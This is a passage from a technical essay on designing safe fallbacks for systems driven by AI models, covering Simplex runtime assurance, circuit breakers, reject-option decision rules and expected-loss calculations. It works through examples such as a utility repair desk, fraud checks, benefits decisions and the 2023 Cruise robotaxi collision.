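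The engineers listed every field in the summary and asked whether its value already existed in the log. More than half did, including times, severity levels and the operators' descriptions. They recorded the answers in a registry that marks each field as either deterministic or in need of a model. The new system then works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code copies the deterministic fields from the log.
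2. The model decides which section each entry belongs in and fills in the fields that need interpretation.
3. Code combines the two, matching them by entry number. If the model has changed a deterministic field, the code keeps the original and logs the attempt.
4. The model links the summary's conclusions to the entries that support them.

On 15 artificial logs, the share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47%. All the remaining failures came from shifts in which operators had recorded no system conditions. The engineers changed the code to state what it had checked and that it had found nothing, which raised the share to 73% and then 100%. The test measured whether sections were present, not whether the model had classified events correctly.

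The registry does not protect everything. In Microsoft's published sample code, the model's answer still determines which entries go into each section, so an entry the model omits will be missing from the section, and an invented entry number will cause an error. The desk's method of dropping unknown items and then adding missing ones would help, perhaps with an "unsorted" section for anything the model left out.

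### Writing the rules in advance

A model can also do its work before any case arrives. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe a system from their company, Aethis, for deciding questions such as whether an insurance policy covers a claim. A language model reads the policy or law and writes formal rules, which must pass test cases written by experts. A deterministic engine then applies the rules in under a millisecond, without calling the model.

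The design is meant for rules with several layers of exceptions. In one invented law, a spacecraft pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence (A). Pilots aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C), but anyone with 1,000 hours is always exempt (D). The engine evaluates this as:

(B and not C) or D or A

A 60-year-old with 999 hours and no licence therefore fails for an orbital mission, and passes after one more hour of flying.

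Simpson and colleagues compared the engine with language models on 20 difficult insurance cases. The engine got all 20 right, and so did GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 at its default setting and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got 19, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. The company's researchers also wrote the cases and the expected answers, so the engine's perfect score mainly shows that its rules match their reading of the policy.

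Their evidence about changes over time is a better argument for the design. Between March and April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61 to 67 correct answers on the same 68 spacecraft cases, with the same model name and prompt. A company that had tested the model in March would not have known about the improvement. The engine's answers change only when someone changes the rules.

If the rules are wrong, the engine produces what Simpson and colleagues call "incorrect but deterministic results", and they describe writing the rules as the bottleneck. The engine also needs structured facts. In a separate test on 949 legal questions, a language model extracted those facts from the text, and the combined system answered 94.8% correctly. That system could not serve as a baseline during a model outage, because the engine would have no facts to apply the rules to. The repair desk would have the same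 problem unless the call handler recorded the important facts from callers' reports by ticking a box.

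## Switching to the baseline and back to the model

A dependable baseline helps only if it takes over in time. This is easy at the repair desk, because the software stores the baseline's order before calling the model and can send it at any moment. A vehicle keeps moving while its software computes, so a baseline that takes over too late may be unable to prevent a crash. Control engineers have worked out precise rules for when to switch to the baseline and when it is safe to switch back.

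### The Simplex architecture

In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published an article on the Simplex architecture, which gives one machine two controllers. The high-performance controller normally runs the machine and may be too complex to verify. When its commands could lead to danger, a decision module switches to the high-assurance controller, which does less but is simple enough to verify. Engineers must also verify the decision module.

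Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers can prove that the slow one sorts correctly but cannot verify the fast one. The fast program may rearrange the list but not add, remove or alter items, and it has a time limit. If it finishes in time and a quick check shows that the items are in order, the system uses its result. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is correct even if the fast program fails.

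This works because code can check whether a list is in order. But there may be no way to tell whether a steering command of four degrees to the left is correct, so Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If so, the decision module lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can handle.

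Foo makes the case for a simple second controller in slides on Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Sha assumes that a program's reliability is e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort put into it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program has a reliability of 0.905. If the team splits the same effort among three equally complex programs and takes a majority vote, reliability falls to 0.833, even if the programs fail independently. But a program a tenth as complex reaches 0.970 with a third of the effort. The formula is only an illustration, but it shows why a team with a fixed amount of effort might prefer one very simple baseline to several complex ones.

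The simple controller also needs protection from the complex one. If both run on one computer and the complex controller uses up the memory, both may stop.

The design is still current. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for robots and vehicles that use large language and vision models.

### Recoverable states

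In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues call a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule. An admissible state is also recoverable if the baseline can take over there and keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state, because it has not hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

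Suppose a car's baseline simply brakes as hard as it can. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the distance it needs to stop as:

v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres to stop. Its state is recoverable as long as the wall is more than 40 metres away.

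Now suppose the wall is 70 metres away, the decision module checks one command per second, and the model's command is to accelerate by 3 metres per second. If the car braked immediately, it would stop with 30 metres to spare. If it accelerated for one second, it would cover 21.5 metres and reach 23 metres per second. It would then need 52.9 metres to stop but have only 48.5, so even if the baseline braked from that moment, the car would hit the wall at about 24 km/h. The decision module therefore has to reject the command while the wall is still 70 metres away.

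The switching point depends on the baseline. With stronger brakes (8 metres per second every second), the car could stop from its original speed in 25 metres, so the module could leave the model in control for longer. On a wet road (4 metres per second every second), the car would need 50 metres, and a module set for a dry road would switch 10 metres too late.

Most machines have more variables than speed and distance. Foo explains that Sha's method looks for an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions, that fits inside the machine's safety limits and that the machine's state never leaves under the simple controller. The method picks the largest such ellipsoid, and the decision module switches to the simple controller before the state crosses the ellipsoid's edge. Some chemical plants have no precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the boundary by experiment.

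### Checking plans as the machine runs

Proving in advance that a baseline is safe can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for this proof by checking each plan before the machine uses it:

1. The model proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller extends the command into a plan that should end safely, for example with the car at a standstill.
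3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe to the end, the module stores it in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

In the car example, the stored plan at the start is to brake immediately.

| Distance to wall | Proposed plan | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | Accelerate for a second, then brake | 74.4 m | Reject |
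| 70 m | Hold speed for a second, then brake | 60 m | Accept and store |
| 50 m | Hold speed for another second, then brake | 60 m | Reject and continue the stored plan |

If the model proposes the second plan, the car holds its speed for a second. When the module rejects the next plan, the car brakes, following the rest of the stored plan, and stops 10 metres from the wall.

The machine starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. After the machine carries out one step of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. This proves that the machine always has a safe plan, even if both controllers are faulty. If a controller crashes or the simulation takes too long, the machine keeps following the stored plan.

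This proof also holds for a module that rejects every new plan, which would prevent the car from reaching its destination. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the model keeps full control. The model's commands must all be recoverable, the baseline must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan.

In one test, fifteen simulated F-16 aircraft had to cross a circle, with neural networks steering them away from each other. Two aircraft collided when the networks acted alone. With Black-Box Simplex, all fifteen crossed and stayed 1,500 feet apart. Its safety guarantee depends on an accurate simulation, and running one at every step may take more computing power than a small vehicle has.

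### Returning control to the model

In the original Simplex design, the baseline stays in control once it has taken over. This is safe, but after one difficult moment a vehicle would lose the benefit of the model for the rest of its journey.

Returning control too early can also cause rapid switching between the model and the baseline. If the car returns control to the model as soon as the car's state is recoverable, the model may accelerate and trigger the baseline again. The baseline then brakes, control returns to the model, and the cycle can repeat several times a second. Such switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller would be stable alone.

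In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) prevent rapid switching between the model and the baseline with a minimum dwell time, the shortest period for which one controller must stay in control. The model regains control only when that period has passed and its next command would keep the robot in the safe region. A fixed period is easy to program, but it has to be long enough for the slowest recovery, so it is longer than most recoveries need.

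Another method requires a larger safety margin to return control to the model than to leave the model in control. In the distributed design from 2020, the software calculates how far the margin could shrink in one step, and returns control only when the margin is several times that size. If the margin can shrink by at most 2 metres per step, for example, the baseline might take over below 2 metres and hand back above 20. After handing back, the baseline would not need to take over again until the tenth step at the earliest.

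The Neural Simplex design of Phan and colleagues can also simulate the model's next commands and return control to the model if none would trigger another switch. While the baseline is in control, the model runs in shadow mode, proposing commands that the machine does not carry out. The software uses these commands to retrain the model.

Phan and colleagues compared two ways to train a controller to balance a pole. When the controller proposed a dangerous command, one method recorded the baseline's safe command instead, and the other recorded the dangerous command with a penalty. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, controllers trained with the first method proposed an unrecoverable command every time, and those trained with the second never did. The first method had removed the examples of dangerous commands the controllers needed to learn from. A software team loses similar information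 if it logs only the final result of each request and not the outputs its validator rejected.

### Tests on a delivery robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how early a real wheeled robot has to switch. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path, as it would on a pavement. It had two baseline controllers, a faster one and a slower one that could recover from more positions. Every 0.05 seconds, the decision module predicted where the current command would take the robot, and switched if neither baseline could recover from that position.

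The researchers injected faults into the main controller while the robot drove in circles. They tested each baseline alone and both together on three sizes of circle, for nine setups in total.

| How far ahead the module looked | Setups that broke the 1 m limit | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 9 of 9 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 9 of 9 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 seconds | 2 of 9 | 1.11 m |
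| 0.75 seconds | 0 of 9 | 0.68 m |

In an idealised simulation, looking 0.05 seconds ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs. That simulation used the same equations as the safety proof, which leave out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. Looking further ahead compensates for some of these effects, but it also means the baseline takes control from the model sooner.

Both failures at 0.50 seconds happened when the robot had two baselines and the software switched straight to the faster one. In the idealised simulation, having both baselines let the robot stray slightly further from the path before a takeover, an average of 0.44 metres compared with 0.39 or 0.41 metres with only one. An extra baseline can therefore give the model more freedom, but it adds another switchover that can go wrong.

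The robot returned control to the main controller once it reached a region where the baseline was certain to stabilise it, so it didn't need a fixed dwell time. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available. In a final trial on an urban course, with a neural network as the main controller and a 0.6-second prediction, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path, and the baseline took over briefly about once per run. With only three runs, this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

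### Deadlines and late answers

Software that sends a request and waits for an answer has the same timing problem. It has to stop waiting for the model while there is still time for the baseline to finish, so the baseline's running time corresponds to the braking distance.

Suppose the repair desk must send a list within 15 seconds, and the utility has replaced its baseline sorting rule with a search that takes up to 4 seconds. Checking and sending the list takes another second. If the search starts only after the model fails, the model has 15 − 4 − 1 = 10 seconds to run. If both start at the same time, the model has 14 seconds. This uses more computing power because the search runs every time, even though the desk discards most of its results. The calculation should use the baseline's slowest running time, not its average, and any retries have to fit within the model's share.

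An answer may arrive after the deadline. Suppose the desk's timer runs out at 07:45:10 and the software sends the baseline order, then the model's list arrives at 07:45:14. If the program is still accepting answers, it may send the crew a second list that contradicts the first. It could also treat the late list as the answer to a later request, by which time the faults may have changed. Each request should therefore have its own number, and the software should accept an answer only if its number matches a request that is still open. One piece of code should choose between the model and the baseline, and it should do so only once per request.

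Discarding the late list could mean losing a better job order, because the list might have put the ventilator second. The desk can recover most of that benefit by building a new list before each job. The crew goes to the live line at 07:45 whichever list is used, and the desk can run the model again with current data before the crew chooses its next job at 08:45.

### Circuit breakers

When a model's service is down, waiting for the full time limit on every request wastes time. A program that receives 20 requests a second and waits 10 seconds for each would soon have 200 waiting at once, and might run out of memory or connections. A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a failing service for a while. It has three states:

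- Closed: requests go to the model as normal, and the breaker counts failures.
- Open: after a set number of failures, such as five in a row, every request goes straight to the baseline.
- Half-open: after a set wait, such as five minutes, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

A breaker is "closed" in the electrical sense when it lets the program use the model, whereas a program that "fails closed" stops using the model.

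The five-minute wait is a dwell time, and the trial requests are a condition for returning. One successful trial is weak evidence of recovery. If the service is still failing half its requests at random, it will pass one trial half the time, but three in a row only one time in eight. The breaker can send the trials in shadow mode, so that users get the baseline's result until the model has passed. If many programs use the same service, they should vary their waiting times so they don't all return at once.

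The team has to decide which failures count toward tripping the breaker. A timeout or network error suggests that the service is down, but a malformed answer may come from one unusual input. If a strange report about F3 makes the model return an unreadable list, the model will fail the same way on every run until the crew deals with F3. A breaker that counted those failures would leave every other fault to the baseline too. It would be better to leave F3 out of the model's input and let the baseline place it.

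### Actions left half done

Switching is harder when the model controls a series of actions and stops partway. Suppose a model directs the repair at F2 one step at a time. It has the control room open switch 14 to cut the power, sends the crew to the line, and then stops answering. The baseline could finish the job, undo the first step or hold everything as it is. Undoing the first step would send power to a line that people are touching. The safe rule is to keep the switch open until the crew confirms that everyone is clear of the line.

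Some unfinished actions may be best undone. If a model has turned down a radio transmitter's power as the first of three changes, restoring the old level is probably safer than leaving the network half adjusted. Programmers should therefore write a rule for handling each action if it is left unfinished, and they should do so before the model can use that action. The software should also record each action as it starts so that the baseline has an accurate record of what is unfinished.

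*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds such rules into a design for mobile phone networks. A language model reviews the network every few minutes and sets policies, such as how much capacity to reserve for each type of service. Faster software without a language model carries out these policies, taking between 10 milliseconds and a second to make decisions. Every action in its catalogue has conditions for use, a maximum size and a way to reverse it. The software takes a few steps at a time, monitors the results, and reverses the steps if they go wrong.

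If the language model times out, the faster software keeps running the last validated plan, and the slower layer retrieves the most recent approved policy. If the model's output breaks a limit, the system rejects it and uses cautious default values. A dwell window prevents the software from reversing a recent change to the same setting, unless a safety rule requires it.

Keeping the last validated plan is a form of failing stale. Black-Box Simplex also keeps a stored plan, but the car's plan stays safe indefinitely because it ends at a standstill. A network plan that suited the traffic at 17:00 may not suit a crowd leaving a stadium at 17:20, so the faster software keeps checking each action against limits on risk and resources. A team that copies the design should probably also set a maximum age for the plan.

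In simulations with 12 radio cells and 20 users, adding the language model reduced resource use by an average of 8.83% across three types of service. The tests did not include a model outage, so they do not show how well the fallback works.

### Giving the model partial weight

The designs so far in this section use either the model's result or the baseline's, but a system can also combine them. At the repair desk, code could average each fault's position in the two lists and break ties using the baseline's order. With the good model list (F2, F4, F5, F1, F3, F6), the combined order is F2, F5, F4, F1, F3, F6. The crew reaches the ventilator at 09:45, an hour later than the model proposed but 20 minutes before the battery runs out. With the plausible but wrong list (F1, F4, F2, F5, F3, F6), the combined order is F2, F1, F5, F4, F3, F6. The live line is first again, but the crew reaches the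 ventilator too late, as it would have with the baseline. Averaging loses part of the model's benefit but protects against some errors that no validator would catch.

Combining the model with the baseline works best when the model supplies evidence rather than a decision. COCO-TAMP, a robot system in the review by Samani and Atkeson, uses the rules of probability to combine a language model's knowledge of where people keep household objects with the robot's own observations. This reduced planning and execution time by 62.7% in simulation. A separate version, in which the model directly updated the robot's estimates of object locations, failed in three of five trials.

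Averaging the model's command with the baseline's can be dangerous. If the model steers left around a post and the baseline steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues cite this kind of cancellation as one reason blended controllers are hard to prove safe.

### Limiting the cost of a wrong prediction

For some decisions, mathematicians can calculate exactly how much a system risks by trusting a prediction. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, without knowing how long the season will last. With b = 10, buying is cheaper if the season lasts more than 10 days. A skier with no prediction can rent for nine days and buy on day 10, which never costs more than 1.9 times what the best choice would have cost.

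A skier who fully trusts a prediction either buys on the first day or never buys. If the skier buys and the season lasts one day, buying costs 10 times as much as renting would have. If the skier never buys, the loss grows without limit as the season gets longer.

*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Purohit, Svitkina and Kumar, 2018) proposes a rule between these extremes. The skier chooses a number λ between 0 and 1, with a lower number meaning more trust in the prediction. If the predicted season is at least b days long, the skier buys on day λb, and otherwise on day b/λ, both rounded up. With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, those are day 5 and day 20.

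| Prediction | Actual season | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 days or more | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Long | 5 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Short | 8 days | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Short | 20 days or more | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The skier pays at most 1 + λ times the best possible cost when the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost however wrong the prediction is. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the first limit from 1.5 to 1.1 but raises the second from 3 to 11.

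The limits hold however bad the model is, so the skier does not need to know its error rate. But they apply to cost, and a rule that at worst triples the cost is no use when the harm is an injury. A team also needs a rule like this for its own problem, and for many problems none is known.

### Learning when to rely on the model

A system that can measure the model's performance can adjust over time how much it relies on the model. CALIPER, another system in Samani and Atkeson's review, helps an optimiser choose which experiment to run next. A language model guesses the results in advance, and CALIPER uses the guesses only if they agree well enough with the measurements so far. It did as well as a system that always used the guesses on tasks where they helped, and better on tasks where they hurt, where it stopped using them.

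Shared errors also limit this method. In the CALIPER study, every language model tested underestimated the same molecular property, and no change of weights could correct this error.

A system that stops using a model gets no new evidence about how well the model performs. Suppose the repair desk switches to the baseline in March because the model put too many lists in the wrong order, and the vendor releases a much better version in April. The desk's records will still cover only the old version. Similarly, a desk that stops checking a good model will not notice if it gets worse. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend continuing to test some cases from every source and giving old results less weight.

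The repair desk can do this in shadow mode, by asking the model for lists that it does not send to the crew and having an experienced dispatcher judge them. If the dispatcher finds no errors in 300 lists, the desk can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At one list every fifteen minutes, collecting 300 takes about three days if the desk tests every list, or a month if it tests one in ten. Testing one in ten gives the dispatcher less work per day, but the crews wait longer for a better model.

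The sample also has to represent the cases the model will handle. Suppose the desk has 1,000 ordinary lists and 100 from storms. It tests 100 of the ordinary lists and finds 1 error, then tests 50 of the storm lists and finds 10. The raw error rate is 11 in 150, or 7.3%, which is too high because storm lists make up a third of the sample but only an eleventh of the total. Each ordinary list in the sample represents 10 lists and each storm list represents 2, so the estimated total is 10 + 20 = 30 errors in 1,100 lists, or 2.7%. The separate rates, 1% on ordinary days and 20% in storms, are more useful because the desk might use the model on ordinary days and the baseline in storms.

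## When failing closed is the right choice

Whether the repair desk should use the model, the baseline, or both with a validator between them depends on how much harm a bad list does, as well as on error rates such as 1% on ordinary days and 20% in storms. A 1% error rate is excellent if a bad list adds half an hour of driving, but terrible if it causes an electrocution. The choice also depends on how many errors the validator catches, how many good lists it rejects, and how much harm the baseline does.

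### The expected loss

Suppose the utility scores each list by the harm it causes beyond that of the best possible order, which scores 0. Five quantities matter:

- p is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong.
- v is the share of those wrong outputs that the validator catches.
- f is the false-rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the validator refuses.
- W is the average loss when a wrong output takes effect.
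- B is the average loss when the baseline's result takes effect.

An output can meet one of four fates.

| Model's output | Validator | How often | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepts it | p(1 − v) | W |
| Wrong | Rejects it | pv | B |
| Correct | Rejects it | (1 − p)f | B |
| Correct | Accepts it | (1 − p)(1 − f) | 0 |

Multiplying each frequency by its loss and adding the results gives the expected loss, which is the average per list over a long run:

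p(1 − v)W + [pv + (1 − p)f]B

The model alone would lose pW, and the baseline alone would lose B.

If p = 0.05, v = 0.6, f = 0.02, W = 100 and B = 10, the model gets 50 of every 1,000 lists wrong. The validator catches 30 of those errors and misses 20, and it also rejects 19 of the 950 correct lists. The validated system loses 2,000 from the 20 missed errors and 490 from the 49 uses of the baseline, an average of 2.49 per list. The model alone loses 5 per list and the baseline alone loses 10.

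If a wrong list causes a loss of 1,000, the validated system loses 20.49 and the model alone loses 50, while the baseline still loses 10. The desk should then send out the baseline's order every time and perhaps keep the model in shadow mode. The validated system and the baseline lose the same amount when a wrong list causes a loss of about 476.

The utility could also make the model worth using again. At W = 1,000, the model would beat the baseline if a validator caught more than 81% of its errors. Limiting what the model can change might also be enough. For example, the rule that keeps severity 1 faults in the first four places lowers W by making the worst lists impossible.

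W is usually the hardest of the five to estimate because a few disasters can dominate it. Suppose 99 in 100 wrong lists cost 50 each and the other costs 10,000. The average is 149.5, and about two-thirds of that comes from the disaster. A team that estimated W from 50 wrong lists would have a 61% chance of seeing no disasters, in which case it would estimate W as 50.

The formula assumes that the model always answers. If it returns nothing 0.83% of the time, which matches the API downtime Anthropic published, the validated system's loss rises only from 2.49 to about 2.55, because the system handles each missing answer by falling back to the baseline, which has a loss of 10.

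### When the baseline does worse on rejected cases

So far we have assumed that B is the same for every list. In practice, the baseline may do worse on the lists that reach it than on the rest. The model is more likely to produce an unusable answer on a morning of long, confusing reports, and the baseline ignores the reports. The programs written by Knight and Leveson's students also tended to fail on the same inputs.

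Suppose the baseline loses 40 per rejected case but still averages 10 over all cases. It now loses 1,960 on the 49 rejected lists, and the validated system loses 3.96 per list at W = 100.

| Losses | Model with validator | Model alone | Baseline alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 100, B = 10 | 2.49 | 5 | 10 |
| W = 1,000, B = 10 | 20.49 | 50 | 10 |
| W = 100, B = 40 on rejected cases and 10 on average | 3.96 | 5 | 10 |

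Validation still pays, but the margin over the model alone has fallen from 2.51 to 1.04. It would disappear if the baseline lost more than about 61 on rejected cases. Of the 49 rejected lists, 30 were wrong and would have cost 3,000 between them, or 61 per rejected list. A worse baseline than that would do more harm than the outputs it replaced. (The comparison makes sense only for outputs that the software could have used. A list containing F9 cannot be carried out at any price.)

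False rejections also do more harm when the baseline is poor. With B = 10, the validator could reject up to 28% of correct lists before the desk did better without it. With B = 40 on rejected cases, the limit is 4.7%. If a stricter parser raised false rejections from 3% to 13%, as the written rule might have done in PolicyGuard, the validator would still be worth using at B = 10 but not at B = 40.

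The utility should therefore run the baseline on the cases the validator rejects and have dispatchers judge the orders.

### Chow's rule

The same comparison works for a single case if the software knows how likely the model's answer is to be right. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition program that may decline to answer. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a refusal cost c. If the likeliest answer has probability m of being right, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − m. The program should therefore refuse when 1 − m is at least c, or equivalently when:

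m ≤ 1 − c

In a fail-closed system, refusing means using the baseline, so c = B ÷ W.

| Loss from a wrong output | Loss from the baseline | c | Use the model's answer only if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | More than 90% likely to be right |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | More than 99% likely to be right |
| 100 | 40 | 0.40 | More than 60% likely to be right |

The validator accepted 951 lists, 20 of them wrong, so an accepted list was 97.9% likely to be right. That is above the 90% threshold but below the 99% one, which explains why the baseline did better when the penalty for a wrong list was 1,000.

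*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the penalty for refusing varies from case to case. The repair desk needs this version because falling back to the baseline does little harm when every urgent fault has the right severity code, but may do serious harm when a severity 2 report mentions a ventilator. In the first case, the desk should accept the model's answer only if it is nearly certain to be correct. In the second, the desk should accept some answers it would otherwise refuse.

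A validator only has to tell which side of a threshold a case falls on, so it does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a yes-or-no question and c = 0.2. The program answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and refuses to answer in between. It therefore gives the same answer at 0.88 as at 0.96.

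Chow also showed that a team can calculate the error rate from how often the system rejects outputs at different thresholds. Suppose the desk raises its threshold from 90% to 92%, and the share of lists it rejects rises from 5% to 6%. Each of the newly rejected lists had between an 8% and a 10% chance of being wrong, so the change prevents errors on about 0.09% of all lists. At W = 100, that reduces the average loss by 0.09 per list, but using the baseline more often adds 0.10, so 92% is slightly too strict.

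The rule works only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the answers that a model rates 95% certain are right only 85% of the time, a desk with a 90% threshold will accept them and lose an average of 15 on each, when the baseline would have lost 10. Before using the model's confidence in the rule, a team should compare it with past results separately for each kind of case, since a model may be overconfident about gas leaks and underconfident about street lamps.

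### Four conditions

The formula leaves out time and treats the baseline as always available. With those added, failing closed is the right choice when four conditions hold:

- **Detection:** the software can recognise the failure while the baseline still has time to work.
- **Baseline:** the baseline's result is acceptable on the cases that reach it.
- **Stakes:** a wrong action costs more than a missed improvement.
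- **Reversibility:** no irreversible step is already under way.

The condition on stakes rules out more systems than it may seem to. If the loss is 15 for a wrong output and 10 for using the baseline, with the other figures as before, the overall loss is 0.79 for the validated system and 0.75 for the model alone. A program that recommends articles may well be in this position, and it needs a validator only for outputs that would crash the page.

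B is the loss when the baseline starts from scratch. If the baseline has to take over a half-finished job, such as the repair at F2, B applies only if the partial work can be reversed first.

### A fraud check

Suppose a bank's model blocks card payments that look fraudulent, and the model goes down for an hour. Customers attempt 100,000 payments in that hour, of which 100 are fraudulent, averaging £200 each. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank £1 in lost fees and goodwill.

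| Rule during the outage | Fraud losses | Cost of refusing genuine payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every payment | £0 | £99,900 | £99,900 |
| Allow every payment | £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
| Refuse payments over £150 | £3,000 | £3,000 | £6,000 |

The last row is based on the assumption that the limit stops £17,000 of the fraud and 3,000 genuine payments. Refusing every payment fails the condition on stakes because, although one fraud costs far more than one wrong refusal, there are 999 genuine payments for every fraudulent one. The fixed limit is better than refusing or allowing every payment, but if the bank had only those two choices, it should fail open, as Cloudflare decided to do for bot detection.

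The answer changes if criminals learn about the outage. With ten times as much fraud, allowing everything would cost £200,000, while the limit would cost about £33,000. The bank should therefore base its rule on the fraud rate it would face during a known outage, which may be much higher than usual.

Holding a £40,000 transfer to a new account for a few hours is a sensible baseline, because the money may be impossible to recover once sent, and the bank can still send or refuse the transfer after the hold. The delay may be a problem for a customer who is buying a house that afternoon.

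### A benefits decision

Suppose a public agency uses a model to screen new claims for housing support, and pays nothing when the model gives no usable answer. The agency's accounts show no cost from this default, but if 900 of 1,000 waiting claims are valid, 900 households go without money they are owed. Some may lose their homes, and paying the arrears later would not reverse an eviction.

The value of B depends on whose losses the agency counts. Refusal will always look safe if the agency counts only money wrongly paid out, but it fails the baseline and reversibility conditions once the agency also counts claimants' losses.

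The agency could instead pay an advance of £100 to anyone who passes a few fixed tests, and have a person decide the rest of the claim by a set date. If all 100 invalid claims passed the tests, their advances would cost £10,000, though the agency might recover some of it. For people who already receive support, the agency could keep paying the last approved amount until a person reviews the case, which is a form of failing stale.

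A further safeguard is to let the model approve claims but never refuse them. Doubtful claims, and claims for which the model returns no answer, would then go to a queue for a human decision, so an outage could delay a claim but not cause a refusal. The queue needs enough staff and a deadline, because a three-month wait has practically the same effect on a claimant as a refusal.

### A medical alarm

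Suppose a hospital ward's heart monitors sound an alarm whenever a reading crosses a fixed limit. They go off 200 times a day, and only 10 of those alarms signal real emergencies. The hospital adds a model that silences 150 of the false alarms.

The model can silence alarms, so when it fails, the software should fail closed by removing that ability and letting every alarm sound. This baseline is clearly acceptable for an hour, because an unnecessary walk to a bedside does little harm, while a missed emergency may kill a patient. But it gets worse as the outage lasts, because after several days tired nurses may start to ignore the alarms.

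Suppose the model does the reverse, and raises early warnings that the fixed limits would miss. A working model of this kind is usually silent, and so is a crashed one, so the design fails the condition on detection unless the hospital adds a way to tell them apart. The model could send a message every ten seconds even when it has nothing to report, and the monitor could show a fault if a message is late. The fixed limits should keep working throughout, so that the hospital loses only the early warnings if the model fails.

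### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A vehicle in traffic has no default that is always harmless. Many driverless cars respond to a serious problem by seeking a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over and stopping. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the lowest-risk state available.

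Koopman reconstructs a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 from investigation reports commissioned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hit the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, and its software classified the collision as a side impact |
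| 0.23 s | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 s | The car came to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | The car began to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connected and saw that it was already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software detected abnormal wheel slip and began to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stopped for good |

The vehicle dragged a woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. Without the wheel-slip check, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 30 metres.

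The car did what its designers intended for a side impact, when moving out of traffic is often sensible. It chose that fallback based on a classification by the same system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. A camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. A much cruder measurement, the speed of a spinning wheel, ended the manoeuvre.

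All four conditions failed. The software did not recognise its mistake in time, pulling over was unacceptable with someone under the car, and blocking a lane would have done very little harm by comparison. The car had also already hit someone, so the fallback started from a situation where pulling over was unsuitable. In Simplex terms, the stopped car was in a recoverable state until it moved again.

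Chow's rule shows how certain the software should have been before moving the car. If driving with a person underneath is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for two minutes, the car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below one in 100,000, which no system can establish when it has just hit an object it cannot identify.

Koopman recommends that after any collision a car wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the software has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone under the car. He suggests that criticism of earlier incidents in which stalled robotaxis blocked streets may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly.

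Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, the company said the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision.

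### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

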